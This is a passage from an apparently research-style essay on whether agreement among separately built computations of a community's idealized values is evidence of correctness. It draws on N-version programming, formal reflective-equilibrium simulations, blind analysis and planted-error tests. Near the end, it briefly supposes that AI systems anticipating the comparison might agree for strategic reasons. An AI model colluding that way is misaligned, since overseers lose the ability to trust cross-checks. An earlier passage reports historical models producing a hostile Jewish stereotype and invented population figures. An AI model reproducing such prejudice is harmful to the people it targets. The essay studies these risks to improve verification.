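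Research on models' internals doesn't settle this either. Kim and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one showing that researchers can translate one model's internal representations of text into another's, and one showing that different models process text in similar ways at similar depths. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that representations of value may converge as descriptive ones do. Descriptive representations could be converging on the world they describe, since text about rivers depends partly on rivers, but there is no agreed equivalent for values. Even on factual questions, more accurate models share more of their mistakes, so similar internals aren't a sign that a particular answer is right.

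### Models trained on separate texts

Researchers have recently built models that come closer to meeting the requirement. Talkie, one of the largest, was trained only on English text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several others, with cutoffs of 1913, 1900, 1899 and 1875. The training texts of these English models still overlap, because a book from 1870 could be in all of them.

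Models in other languages are better candidates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese with a deliberate knowledge cutoff. Goldfish, an earlier project, provides single-language models for 350 languages. But even corpora with no sentences in common can draw many of their ideas from the same sources. Polish and English writers had both read the Bible, and modern text in almost any language includes translations from English.

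Nobody appears to have asked a set of such models the same moral questions and compared their answers. In the nearest study, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people predicted whether a model would call various morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Half the design used Talkie and the other half used gpt-5.5, a modern model. People who had dealt with Talkie became less inclined to think that the past was more moral than the present. This suggests they found its verdicts worse than they had expected, but the experiment was about people's opinions and wasn't designed to show why two models agree.

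The Polish models provide a little evidence. When the researchers gave them a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", one continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, and another with invented population figures. A neutral opening produced a birth notice. At least when the prompt names the topic, then, these models reproduce the prejudices of the people who wrote their training text. Shared text and shared human values both predict this. The result doesn't refute moral truth as an explanation, because the models were only continuing text in imitation of the people who wrote it and had not been asked to reflect.

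Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 responses back to an open model's training data and found that only about 3% of the text matched word for word. The matching passages came from different sources depending on the language of the response, but the reasoning was similar across languages. This suggests that models generalize from varied moral writing instead of copying it. However, a single model learned from all those sources, so the similarity may come from the model rather than from anything Hindi and Russian writers had in common.

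A proper test would have to keep modern material out of both the historical model's source text and its later training. Yakura and colleagues point out that the knowledge cutoff has to hold in the finished system as well as in the base model. If a developer uses a modern model to teach a historical one to hold a conversation, the historical model may also learn modern morals. Modern AI tools for reading scanned pages can insert present-day facts into old text, so Talkie's developers avoided them.

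The other problem is that the historical models are weak. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but commercial models did much better at writing answers themselves. No model was fully persuasive. A Polish model and a Chinese one might therefore disagree about whether a village may divert a river from its neighbours only because one of them misinterpreted the question. Researchers could reduce this risk by first checking, with documents kept out of training, that each model can report what the writers in its training data thought, and then comparing moral verdicts only on subjects where both models pass.

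## Agreement among different specifications of reflection

Models trained on separate texts would share fewer errors, but the teams using them would still be following the same specification. If that specification leaves out the tenants, every computation that follows it faithfully will leave them out too, whatever text its model was trained on.

### What a second specification can reveal

Testing does little to remove faults that come from the specification. In an experiment at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, three versions of one program had 104 known faults between them, 12 of which came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only 2 of the 12 specification faults. Testers take the specification as given, and so would any extra programmers the community hired.

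A version built to a different specification can expose an omission like leaving out the tenants, because it may give a different answer to the questions where the tenants matter. In Littlewood and Miller's model, it would be like a second method for which different questions are hard.

Using different specifications only works if they differ in what they ask for. John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis ran an experiment with specifications in three languages, all written by the same author. According to Knight and Leveson, they reported finding 21 related faults. Using three languages therefore didn't prevent related faults, though the number doesn't show how many of them began with the author.

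Changing the specification language can still make a difference. McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity*, examined nine versions of a communication protocol and cite evidence that a formal specification language can have a large effect on the resulting program. A programmer may check a boundary case when working from one language that she would overlook when working from another. A strict language may even require the author to say who counts as a member. But if he thinks of the members as the landowners, he will give that same definition whether he uses English, logic or a flow chart.

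Two specifications differ only superficially if their correct outputs would be the same whatever the facts about the community's members. Two translations of one document differ only in this way. Ten years of private study and a long public assembly differ more substantially, because a farmer who is easily swayed by his neighbours might end up with different views under each. Since these two procedures could have disagreed, their agreement would be some evidence of correctness.

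Having several authors helps only if the authors would leave out different things. Three landowners who have never met may each forget the tenants.

### Agreement among false models

Biologists have a similar problem with mathematical models, all of which simplify the populations they describe. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins suggested studying the same question with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model. As Levins put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". His example was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions, which he derived from three rather different models.

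Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that false models can agree on something false. If we know that one model in a set is true, then whatever they all imply must be true, but it isn't clear why their agreement should be evidence of anything if we know that they are all false. Usually we don't know whether any of them is true, and they may agree because they all share an assumption. Orzack and Sober also questioned what it means to call models independent, since models of the same thing usually have a lot in common.

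To satisfy Orzack and Sober, the community would need a reason to think that at least one of its specifications is adequate. Having several can help. Suppose each of three specifications has a 50% chance of being adequate. If their faults are unrelated, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one is adequate, in which case a unanimous answer from faithful versions must be right. If the same omission would ruin all three, the chance is still only 50%.

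Michael Weisberg replied in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that agreement is only the start of the method. The next step is to find the structure that the agreeing models share and that produces the result. For example, many models of predators and prey imply that a poison which kills both will increase the proportion of prey. This is because in all of these models, the growth of the predator population depends on the prey, and prey deaths depend on the predators. The analysis therefore supports the conditional claim that if a population has this structure, poison will increase the proportion of prey, other things being equal. Biologists still have to find out whether the fish in a particular lake have this structure.

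Applying Weisberg's approach to the water case would require specifications whose parts an analyst can remove. Suppose several specifications lead to the seventh proposal, and the result disappears whenever the analyst removes the members' concern for their children. The community then has the conditional claim that members who keep this concern will choose the seventh proposal on reflection. It can then ask whether the real members would keep it. If the result disappears only when the analyst removes the minutes of the meetings, the shared structure is a feature of the records, and the agreement is weak evidence about the members.

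Jonah Schupbach argued in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) that another model or experiment is different enough to be worth adding if it can rule out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. In the case of Brownian motion, for example, someone who sees particles from many kinds of pollen jittering in water might think that they move because they are alive. Looking at pollen from another hundred plants wouldn't test this explanation, but looking at powdered rock would, and powdered rock also jitters.

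On this account, the community should start by listing the ways its specifications could agree without being right. One is that they all leave out the tenants. A specification that includes the tenants would help rule this out, but one that only extends the period of study from ten years to twenty would not. Another is that they all let the most talkative members dominate, which a specification with no discussion would test. This is probably the most practical of these standards, since it doesn't require anyone to know that any specification is wholly right. But it can only eliminate explanations somebody has thought of, and the tenants are a problem because nobody thought of them.

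All of this assumes that the specifications are meant to capture a fact about what the members would value. If there is no such fact apart from the procedure, their agreement shows only that the choice of procedure doesn't affect the decision.

### A model of reflection that a computer can run

Most descriptions of reflection are too vague for anyone to test how changing one assumption would change the result. The main exception is a formal model of reflective equilibrium, a method named by John Rawls that goes back to Nelson Goodman. In this method, a person starts with judgments about a subject and looks for principles that account for them. When the two conflict, she adjusts one or the other, and repeats this until they fit together.

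Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned this into rules that a program can follow. A subject consists of a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the arguments that connect them. The person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They can't include a sentence and its negation, but they may contain contradictions that are less obvious. Her theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles. It has to be fully consistent, and its content is everything that follows from it. The program scores each combination of commitments and theory by

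Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F.

The weights αA, αS and αF add up to 1. A stands for account, which is how well the theory's content matches the commitments. S is systematicity, which is high when a few principles imply many sentences. F is faithfulness to the commitments the person started with. If the list has N sentences, not counting negations, then

A = 1 − (d/N)²

S = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / (number of sentences in the theory's content))²

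F = 1 − (c/N)².

Here the penalty *d* adds 1 for each commitment the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each sentence it implies on which the person has no view. The variable *c* is the number of starting commitments she has dropped or reversed. New commitments don't reduce F.

The program first picks the theory that gives the highest Z with the current commitments. It then keeps that theory and picks the commitments that give the highest Z, and it repeats both steps until nothing changes. Z never falls and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the process always stops. The result is a full equilibrium if no other combination has a higher Z and the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else.

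### Four sentences about killing and letting die

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example based on well-known thought experiments about a runaway trolley that will kill five workmen unless somebody intervenes. It has four sentences:

1. A judge must not have someone executed on a false charge, even to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one workman instead of five.
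3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and the negation of sentence 2. The person initially accepts sentences 1, 2 and 3 and has no view on sentence 4. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Freivogel reports the end point of the process, and the steps leading to it follow from the formulas.

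In the first step, the person needs a theory. If she takes sentence 4 as her only principle, it contradicts one commitment and implies one sentence on which she has no view, so *d* is 1.3 and A is 1 − (1.3/4)², or about 0.894. S is 1 because there is only one principle, and F is 1 because she hasn't changed any commitments yet. The total is

Z = 0.55 × 0.894 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.942.

She could instead use her three judgments as the principles. They account for her commitments almost perfectly, with A at about 0.994, but they are unsystematic, with S at 0.75, because the three principles imply only four sentences. Z comes to about 0.909, which is lower than the Z for sentence 4. No other theory scores higher than sentence 4 either.

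In the second step, she revises her commitments to suit the theory. If she adds sentence 4 but holds on to sentence 2, Z is 0.966. If she gives up sentence 2 and accepts its negation, A rises to 1 while F falls to 1 − (1/4)², or 0.9375, and Z is 0.994. That is the best she can do. Her theory now implies exactly what she believes, and another round changes nothing, so she is in full equilibrium. She began by thinking that the bystander may turn the trolley and ends by thinking that he must let the five die. (The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson came to the same conclusion in 2008.)

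### One person, several procedures

The weights are part of the specification, and nobody knows what they should be. According to Beisbart and colleagues, reflective equilibrium may require particular weights, the weights may depend on the subject, or each person may be free to choose her own. The same person could therefore reflect under different weights, which is a simple case of applying different procedures to the same starting views.

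She could plausibly either adopt sentence 4 and give up sentence 2, as before, or keep her three judgments as principles and reject sentence 4. By the formulas, giving up sentence 2 is better whenever αS is more than a quarter of αF. If systematicity has a weight of only 0.05 and the other two have 0.475 each, she keeps all her judgments and still thinks that the bystander may turn the trolley.

The shape of the formula can also reverse the verdict. Each measure squares the shortfall before subtracting it from 1, so small shortfalls barely lower the score. Another designer might leave out the squares, and nobody has strong moral intuitions about this choice.

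| Formula | Weights (A, S, F) | Z if she gives up sentence 2 | Z if she keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.994 | 0.913 |
| Not squared | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.975 | 0.825 |
| Squared | 0.475, 0.05, 0.475 | 0.970 | 0.988 |
| Squared | 0.42, 0.18, 0.40 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| Not squared | 0.42, 0.18, 0.40 | 0.900 | 0.910 |

Under Freivogel's weights, her conclusion is the same with or without the squares. Under weights of 0.42, 0.18 and 0.40, the conclusion depends on whether the squares are included. If a team tried only one of these sets of weights, whether it reported its result as robust could depend on which set it tried.

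Beisbart and colleagues proved that if several sets of weights lead from the same starting views to the same best outcomes, so does every weighted average of them. This makes the weights easier to check. Under the squared formula, giving up sentence 2 comes out best with weights of 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 and with weights of 0.42, 0.18, 0.40, so it also comes out best with any weighted average of the two. If three sets lead to the same best outcomes, so does every set in the triangle between them.

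This is close to what Orzack and Sober asked for. If the members were sure that the right weights lay somewhere in the triangle, they could trust the result without knowing exactly what those weights were. But the theorem covers only changes to the weights, so the result might not hold without the squares or with a different list of sentences.

The way designers choose weights may also make their procedures agree. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that one could look for the weights that make the results most plausible and closest to what the method's supporters expect. That is a reasonable way to find out what the method is, but if three teams each adjust their weights until the results look plausible to them, their procedures will tend to agree wherever the teams already agreed.

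### Many people, one procedure

Instead, the larger simulations mostly test whether people with different starting views converge when they all follow the same procedure. The results bear on whether the members' reflected views would cohere, but they don't test the procedure, because an inadequate procedure can also produce convergence.

Freivogel generated 13,000 artificial subjects, each with seven sentences, their negations and between five and eight random arguments. For each subject he drew two random sets of starting commitments, as if for two people, which made 26,000 runs. All runs used the weights from his trolley example. He chose these weights because they were good at producing full equilibria, and he analysed only the 13,621 runs (52%) that reached one.

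Even one person can have several possible equilibria, because the program chooses at random when two options score equally well. Beisbart and colleagues give an example with two rival principles, each of which accounts for three of a person's five starting judgments and contradicts one of the other two. Neither scores better, so a random choice decides which theory she will hold permanently. Of the 13,621 starting points in Freivogel's runs that led to a full equilibrium, 10,440 (77%) led to only one.

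In 2,444 pairs, each person had exactly one full equilibrium. The two people reached the same one in 648 of these pairs, or about 27%. So even when reflection gave each person a definite answer, the two answers usually differed.

Freivogel also measured weaker kinds of agreement. He calls two sets of views compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. He compared every combination of the two people's possible equilibria, which gave 7,368 pairings. The starting views were compatible in 7% of the pairings, and the final views were compatible in 31%. Reflection made 27% of the incompatible pairings compatible, but it also made 17% of the compatible ones incompatible. That can happen when the only theories that fit both people's views are clumsy, so each person picks a neater one and their choices conflict.

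The rise from 7% to 31% overstates how much reflection brought views together. A set of views that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other set, and random starting views often contradict themselves. Some pairs may therefore have become compatible mainly because each person removed her own contradictions. When Freivogel compared views sentence by sentence, reflection made them only slightly more similar.

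In a second experiment, he took 30 subjects and started the process from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments. For a typical subject, 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones. In this model, then, reflective equilibrium clearly doesn't justify as many positions as people bring to it, as critics have worried it might. But it also didn't rule out accepting or rejecting any particular sentence. In all 30 subjects, every sentence was accepted in some equilibria and rejected in others, depending on the starting commitments.

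Freivogel suggests that the agreement comes from systematicity. Few theories derive many claims from few principles, so people who all want such a theory have fewer to choose from. His other simulations support this, since the share of compatible outcomes was low when systematicity had little weight and high when it had a lot. Much of the agreement therefore comes from a preference for systematic theories that the designer gave to everyone. If the members of the farming community have that preference themselves, a good specification should include it. If they would rather keep a few exceptions for widows and orchards, the procedure will produce agreement on something they wouldn't accept.

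These subjects are also tiny. Freivogel points out that a realistic case can easily involve more than a hundred sentences, which allows more than 10⁴⁷ possible sets of commitments and far more chances for ties. He takes the results to support pluralism, the view that reflection can justify several different positions.

### When small choices add up

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model, in which people meet cases one at a time instead of surveying a whole subject. Each case has five features, each present or absent, so there are 32 possible cases. In the water community, a case might be a request for extra water, and its features might include whether the household has small children and whether it rents its land. A principle is a central case plus a tolerance, which is how far another case may differ from the central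 one and still fall under the principle.

The person has intuitions about whether to accept or reject some of the cases. If an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can ignore it, put the case off, change the tolerance or move to a new central case. There are 128 possible equilibria, excluding those where she accepts everything or nothing, so if all were equally likely, two people would reach the same one by chance less than 1% of the time.

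Groups of ten rarely converged on a few equilibria. Unless their members had a great deal in common, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Averaged over the other settings, groups that started with different principles always converged less than groups that started with the same principle.

The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that people may fail to converge because they have different starting points. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that even people who start with the same principle and intuitions can diverge. One person deals with a conflict by widening her tolerance and another by changing his central case, and each choice limits that person's later options. When more cases came with intuitions, such conflicts arose more often and the group spread further apart.

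This part of the study does bear on what happens when the procedure varies. Two people who share a starting point but meet the cases in a different order, or prefer different ways of handling conflicts, are in effect following slightly different procedures. The specification "let the farmer reflect for ten years" doesn't fix the order of cases or the way to handle conflicts. Three teams might settle these differently without noticing that they had made a choice, and their versions could then disagree even though all three followed the specification.

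Groups did stay close together when they had the same starting principle, order of cases, way of handling conflicts, ranking of the features by importance, and proportion of cases with intuitions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would have all this in common. But three computations could easily share all of it if their teams used default settings written by one engineer.

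Agreement is unsurprising under these conditions. A group that starts with one principle already agrees, so the simulation measures how much of that agreement survives. If nobody has an intuition about any case, nobody has a reason to change anything, and everyone ends where they started. Baumgaertner and Lassiter point out more generally that convergence between two people may reflect similar choices in applying the method, "as opposed to something about the domain" they are thinking about.

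They also tried building a pattern into the intuitions, so that every case that seemed acceptable had a certain feature and every case that seemed unacceptable lacked it. This made convergence more likely when no more than about a tenth of the cases came with intuitions. Above that, it made no difference because the extra conflicts obscured the pattern. If the same is true of richer models, giving each version more information about the members could make the versions agree less often, even when there is something real for them to find.

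This model may exaggerate the divergence because people in it never reconsider a case once they have classified it. An early mistake therefore constrains everything that follows. Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted this rule to ensure that each person reaches an equilibrium, and they acknowledge that guaranteeing this may make it harder for the group to share one. People in the model by Beisbart and colleagues can revise any commitment at every step, which may partly explain why Freivogel found more agreement.

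The agents in both models do not communicate with each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who told each other their principles and verdicts would converge much faster, as judges do when they follow precedent. But they mention teachers who tell students which verdict on a thought experiment is most widely accepted. Students who learn a verdict this way add no more evidence for it than the followers of Goldman's guru add for his views.

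### Variants of the same model

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, come closest to a systematic comparison of procedures. They ran the original model and three variants over a wide range of weights, starting views and numbers of sentences. Some variants use a formula without squares, and some search only among views close to the current ones, which is more like how people think.

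They found that the models' behaviour depends crucially on setup details such as the weights and the number of sentences. They therefore drew no general conclusion about which variant performs best, and recommended choosing one to suit the context. This is a problem for a designer who hoped to justify a specification by showing that it works well everywhere.

They mainly measured how well each variant performs, such as how often it reaches a full equilibrium or produces consistent views. Two variants could have identical success rates and still lead the same farmer to different proposals, while two with very different success rates might usually agree when both succeed. Testing whether the members' conclusions are robust would require giving each variant the same starting views and comparing the conclusions one by one.

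All four variants reward the same three things and start from the same list of sentences and arguments. If the list has no sentence about the tenants, no variant can arrive at one. By Schupbach's standard, even a high rate of matching conclusions could rule out the explanation that the result comes from the squares or the program's search method, but not the explanation that it comes from a bad list.

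One finding did hold across all four variants. When account had more weight than faithfulness, there were settings at which every variant did well at producing consistent views. This is unsurprising, because each variant rewards people for matching a theory that has to be consistent. The finding is also about the form of people's views rather than their content, since a farmer could be consistent whether she ended up supporting the fourth proposal or the seventh.

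## Building and testing versions so that their agreement tells more

Versions built by different methods to different specifications can still agree for a bad reason if their builders know one another's results. Suppose the first of the three teams finishes in spring, and everyone in the valley hears that its version returned the seventh proposal. In summer, the second team's version returns the fourth. The team assumes it has made a mistake, finds a real one in how the program treats absent members, and fixes it. Now the program returns the second proposal. The team fixes another real mistake, the program returns the seventh, and the team stops looking. Both repairs were honest, but the team stopped because its result matched the first team's, and it might have found more mistakes if it had continued.

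### Stopping when the results match

Physicists may have done something like this with the speed of light. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, lists the main measurements, in kilometres per second:

| Year | Measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 |
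| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 ± 2 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

The accepted value is now about 299,792.5, so the first four results were all 16 to 22 too low. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values, put the speed at 299,776 ± 4, about four standard deviations below the accepted value.

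In 1957 Birge reviewed eight of the early results, which six investigators had obtained by four completely different methods. The results agreed about twice as well as their stated errors should have allowed. He thought it unlikely that the remaining errors of different methods would have the same direction and roughly the same size. His explanation was that a new precision apparatus usually gives results far from the accepted value at first, so the investigator looks for the cause until a result comes out close to that value, and then stops looking.

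This is a conjecture about other people's behaviour, and Isaac's account suggests that overconfidence also played a part. Birge took the 1935 team's uncertainty to be 6 after separating their "good" observations from the "bad" ones. With all the observations included, the uncertainty is 13.3, which puts the modern value only 1.3 standard deviations away. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* gives only limited support to a similar story often told about the charge of the electron, which Robert Millikan measured slightly too low in 1913. It finds only two experiments by other methods that seem tied to his value, and the error bar of one includes the modern figure.

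Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements and recommended values with later ones and found that physicists consistently understated their errors. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of the 306 estimates of particle properties they looked at fell outside a range that should have missed only 2%. In seven other sets of estimates, the share outside the range was between 7% and 57%, with a median of 14%. These figures don't show how much of the problem came from stopping early.

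The low value for the speed of light lasted until people compared it with something outside the laboratory. During the Second World War, British and American forces located aircraft by timing radar signals, and British engineers noticed that the recommended speed gave slightly wrong positions. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting the American system for surveying, found that its distances didn't match those surveyed on the ground. After checking his equipment for faults, he calculated which speed would make the two sets of distances match. Nobody can check idealized values against an outside measurement like this, so the community can't count on a later discovery to correct the three teams.

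### Hiding the answer until the work is done

The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis, a remedy that some physicists already used. As MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) define it, researchers make every decision about the analysis and debug every program before they see the results. Usually a computer program alters the data to hide the answer and reverses the change at the end. Researchers then can't keep making corrections until the expected number appears, because they don't know which corrections bring the result closer to it.

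Isaac describes an elaborate case at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, where researchers measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. An outsider secretly changed the rate of the clock that timed the data. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with its own additional secret change. When every group had finished, the collaboration removed those six changes and compared the results. It corrected for the clock only after deciding to publish, so the groups learned whether their results agreed before anyone knew the final value.

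The farming community could copy both stages. A clerk outside the teams runs each program and reports its choice as a code letter, using a different code for each team. After the teams submit their final programs, the clerk translates the choices into a common code. Everyone then learns, for example, that all three versions chose proposal K, and decides whether the work was good enough to rely on. The clerk reveals that K is the seventh proposal only after that decision. This also protects the process from landowners who would call for more checking only if they disliked the answer.

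Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that blinding needs at least two parties, one to hide the data and one to design the analysis. MacCoun and Perlmutter describe two main obstacles to blinding. One is motivation, since blinding makes it harder for researchers to get the results they want. The other is the difficulty of hiding an answer while leaving visible what people need for their work. For example, a programmer looking for a fault wants to see how many litres each household gets, but those figures may reveal the proposal. If blinding is impractical, the teams can at least seal their outputs by depositing their final programs and answers with the clerk before anyone opens any of them.

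Neither measure removes an error that the versions already share, such as one from the minutes of the meetings. Blinding also keeps a team from seeing its own answer, so the team can't notice when that answer leaves the widow with no water.

Teams can discuss their methods while their results stay sealed. In *Many hands make tight work*, Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Each team chose its own method. The organizers then circulated anonymous descriptions of the methods without the results, and the teams criticized one another's choices and revised their own. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and the median estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a red card. Individual estimates ranged from a slight effect in the opposite direction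 to a very large one.

An exchange like this would let one team tell the others that they had forgotten the tenants, before anyone could see which proposal the correction favoured. But no one in the football project considered whether a player was darker or lighter than most of his teammates, and the project's design couldn't expose that gap.

### Keeping a record of repairs

After the clerk opens the outputs, the teams should fix any problems the comparison reveals, but the community also needs to know what the versions returned before the repairs.

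The versions in the earlier calculations are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors spread over ten wrong proposals. On 1,000 questions, two of them agree on 644 and are right on 640 of those, or 99.4%. If the second team instead reworks its program wherever its answers differ from the first team's, and stops when the two match, the versions agree on all 1,000 questions but are right on only 800, the same number as the first version alone.

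The community needs a record to tell the original 644 questions from the other 356. With one, it could still put great trust in the 644 and would know not to rely on the first version for the rest, where that version is right only 45% of the time.

Repairs can bring both versions closer to the truth. A reviewer who doesn't know how a change affects the output can judge whether it corrects a real mistake. The teams should also examine some of the questions on which they agreed from the start, with as much effort as they would spend on a disagreement. If they investigate only disagreements, they won't check the answers where both versions made the same error.

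### Different authors, methods and data

Before construction begins, the community could also ask people from different traditions to write the specifications, such as a property lawyer, a village priest and an organizer from the tenants' union. The lawyer may take existing water rights as the starting point for reflection, while the organizer may treat them as one more thing to reflect on. If both specifications lead to the seventh proposal, the result doesn't depend on which of these two ways water rights are treated.

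This fails if the authors all overlook the same thing, and none of these three is likely to mention the eels. It also fails if the landowners pick all three authors. If one specification leads to the fourth proposal, critics of that proposal can say that the specification's author misunderstood the question. To prevent this, each author should say, before anyone opens the outputs, which of the other specifications are acceptable readings of the question.

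Methods with different weak points help because they make mistakes on different questions. The community can find these weak points by testing each method on questions with known answers, and then pair methods that fail on different questions. This testing won't help with questions that no method can handle, which may include those in population ethics.

Training data are harder to separate. Two teams can use language models trained on texts with no sentences in common, but both still have to learn about the same few dozen households. Teams could divide the local evidence, with one taking the minutes, another the interviews and a third the account books, but each version would be based on less evidence.

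Dividing the evidence among the versions may be worthwhile even if it makes each one less accurate. Suppose a shared error affects 10% of questions, and three versions that use all the evidence are each right 80% of the time on the rest. By the earlier formula, their unanimous answers are right 82% of the time. If dividing the evidence lowers the 80% to 70% but halves the rate of shared error, unanimous answers are right 87% of the time. But the versions would be unanimous on only 38% of questions instead of 56%, so the community would have to pause more often.

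### Trials with known answers

None of these measures shows how often the community's versions share an error. To find out, the community needs to test them on questions that have known answers and resemble the ones it cares about.

One way to get them is for a group separate from the three teams to write a program that simulates a community of farmers, each with starting judgments and a rule for revising them. The formal model of reflective equilibrium by Beisbart and colleagues could supply the rule. The group runs the program to the end and records what each simulated community would choose on reflection. It then generates the evidence a real community would leave behind, such as minutes of meetings in which the tenants seldom speak. The three versions receive only this evidence and the specification, and the group compares their answers with the recorded ones.

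Suppose we run two versions on 1,000 simulated communities, each with eleven proposals, and each version is wrong on 200 of the communities. The middle column shows the results we would expect if the errors were independent, and the right-hand column shows an invented but plausible result.

| | Independent errors | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 690 |
| Only one right | 320 | 220 |
| Both wrong, different proposals | 36 | 40 |
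| Both wrong, same proposal | 4 | 50 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 99.4% | 93.2% |

The fourth row matters most. The second version agrees with the first 86% of the time when the first is right (690 out of 800) and 25% of the time when it is wrong (50 out of 200). Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the first version is right by about 3.5. If that ratio also held on harder questions, where one version is right half the time, agreement would raise confidence in the first version from 50% to about 78%.

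Tieman and Markou use a slightly different figure for language models. They calculate how often two models give the same wrong answer among the cases where at least one of them is wrong, which here is 50 out of 310, or 16%. They then correct for wrong answers that are common among models in general, using how often the other models in the study choose them. The corrected figure would help the community choose which versions to pair. The community should use the uncorrected figure to decide how far to trust an agreed answer, because it counts common mistakes in full.

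The teams will want to improve their versions after seeing the results. The group should then measure the rate again on new simulated communities, because the teams will have fixed the faults that the first set happened to reveal.

History is the other source of known answers. A version could use a village's records from 1840 to estimate what its people would value on reflection, and the testers could compare this estimate with what the villagers believed in 1880. The version would have to use a language model trained only on text from before 1840, since a modern model's training data may include information about what the villagers later believed. Models trained only on old text exist, but they are still weak.

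The larger problem is that later views aren't necessarily better informed. Suppose that by 1880 the village no longer lets newcomers use the common spring. The villagers may have learned that the spring was running dry, which is the kind of reason an idealization procedure should respond to. Or a mill owner may have bought the local newspaper, or the people who used to defend the newcomers may have died or moved away. A version that correctly worked out what the villagers of 1840 would think with more information could then be marked wrong for failing to predict the mill owner's influence.

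Mistakes in the answer key can distort the measured rate of shared errors. Suppose two versions are both right on 69% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 5%, and the historical key is wrong on a random 10%. About a tenth of the answers both versions got right will then look like shared errors, and the measured rate will be about 12% instead of 5%. The measured rate can also be too low, because if the versions and the later villagers share a prejudice, the trial will count agreement on it as success. Testers could use only cases where people recorded what changed their minds, but there would be fewer of these, and people don't always know why they changed their minds.

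The community could also run a smaller trial with its real members. It could choose twenty of them at random, give them the facts and a month to discuss the water, and have each version predict beforehand what the group will conclude. This tests predictions about the right people, but a version could pass and still be wrong about what they would conclude after ten years of reflection.

### Whether the measured rate carries over

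A shared-error rate measured in a trial is useful only if the rate on the real questions is similar. Nobody has tested this for idealized values, and the evidence from other fields is mixed. In NASA's experiment, the benefit of voting among the same programs differed greatly between sensor states. The measure that Tieman and Markou took from open-ended prompts carried over only weakly to ten unrelated benchmarks, and for six of them the uncertainty range included zero effect.

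Nogueira and colleagues defend short contest problems as a reasonable substitute for real software, because engineers apply N-version programming to single components with well-defined jobs. Some parts of the water computation are well defined, such as combining the members' wishes once a version has predicted them, but predicting how a farmer's loyalties would change over ten years is not. A rate measured on simulated farmers probably understates the difficulty of such predictions, because simulated farmers have only the complications that somebody thought to give them.

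The trial also assumes that the specification is right. If the group that invents the farmers defines their idealized values the same way the three teams do, the trial can't show that the definition is bad.

The group can get some idea of how well its results carry over to real people by gradually making the simulated communities more complicated. If matching wrong answers rise from 1% of questions to 3% and then 9% as the farmers acquire more conflicting loyalties, the rate among real people will probably be higher still. A rate that stayed near 5% would be more reassuring. Systems that can anticipate the comparison might also agree for strategic reasons, however often they make honest errors.

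### Planted errors

A trial with known answers measures errors that occur naturally. The community can also introduce an error deliberately and see whether comparing the versions reveals it. In a related practice, physicists insert fake data to test an analysis. BenZvi's *Measurement and Bias* lists this among the ways to fight bias.

The clerk adds a false entry to a copy of the minutes, such as a promise in 1950 that the upper farms would always get water first, and gives it to all three teams without telling them about the change. If the versions that rely on the minutes switch to a proposal that favours the upper farms, while the version that relies on interviews doesn't, comparing them exposes the flaw. If all three switch together, their agreement is weak evidence wherever the minutes are wrong. The test doesn't require knowing the right division of the water, because the clerk only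 compares the outputs before and after the change.

Suppose the clerk plants 40 such flaws, one at a time. Ten change no output and are harmless. Of the other 30, 18 make the versions disagree and 12 move them all to the same new answer, so comparison catches 60% of the harmful flaws. If comparison has also exposed six real flaws in the records, a rough estimate is ten in all, with four still hidden.

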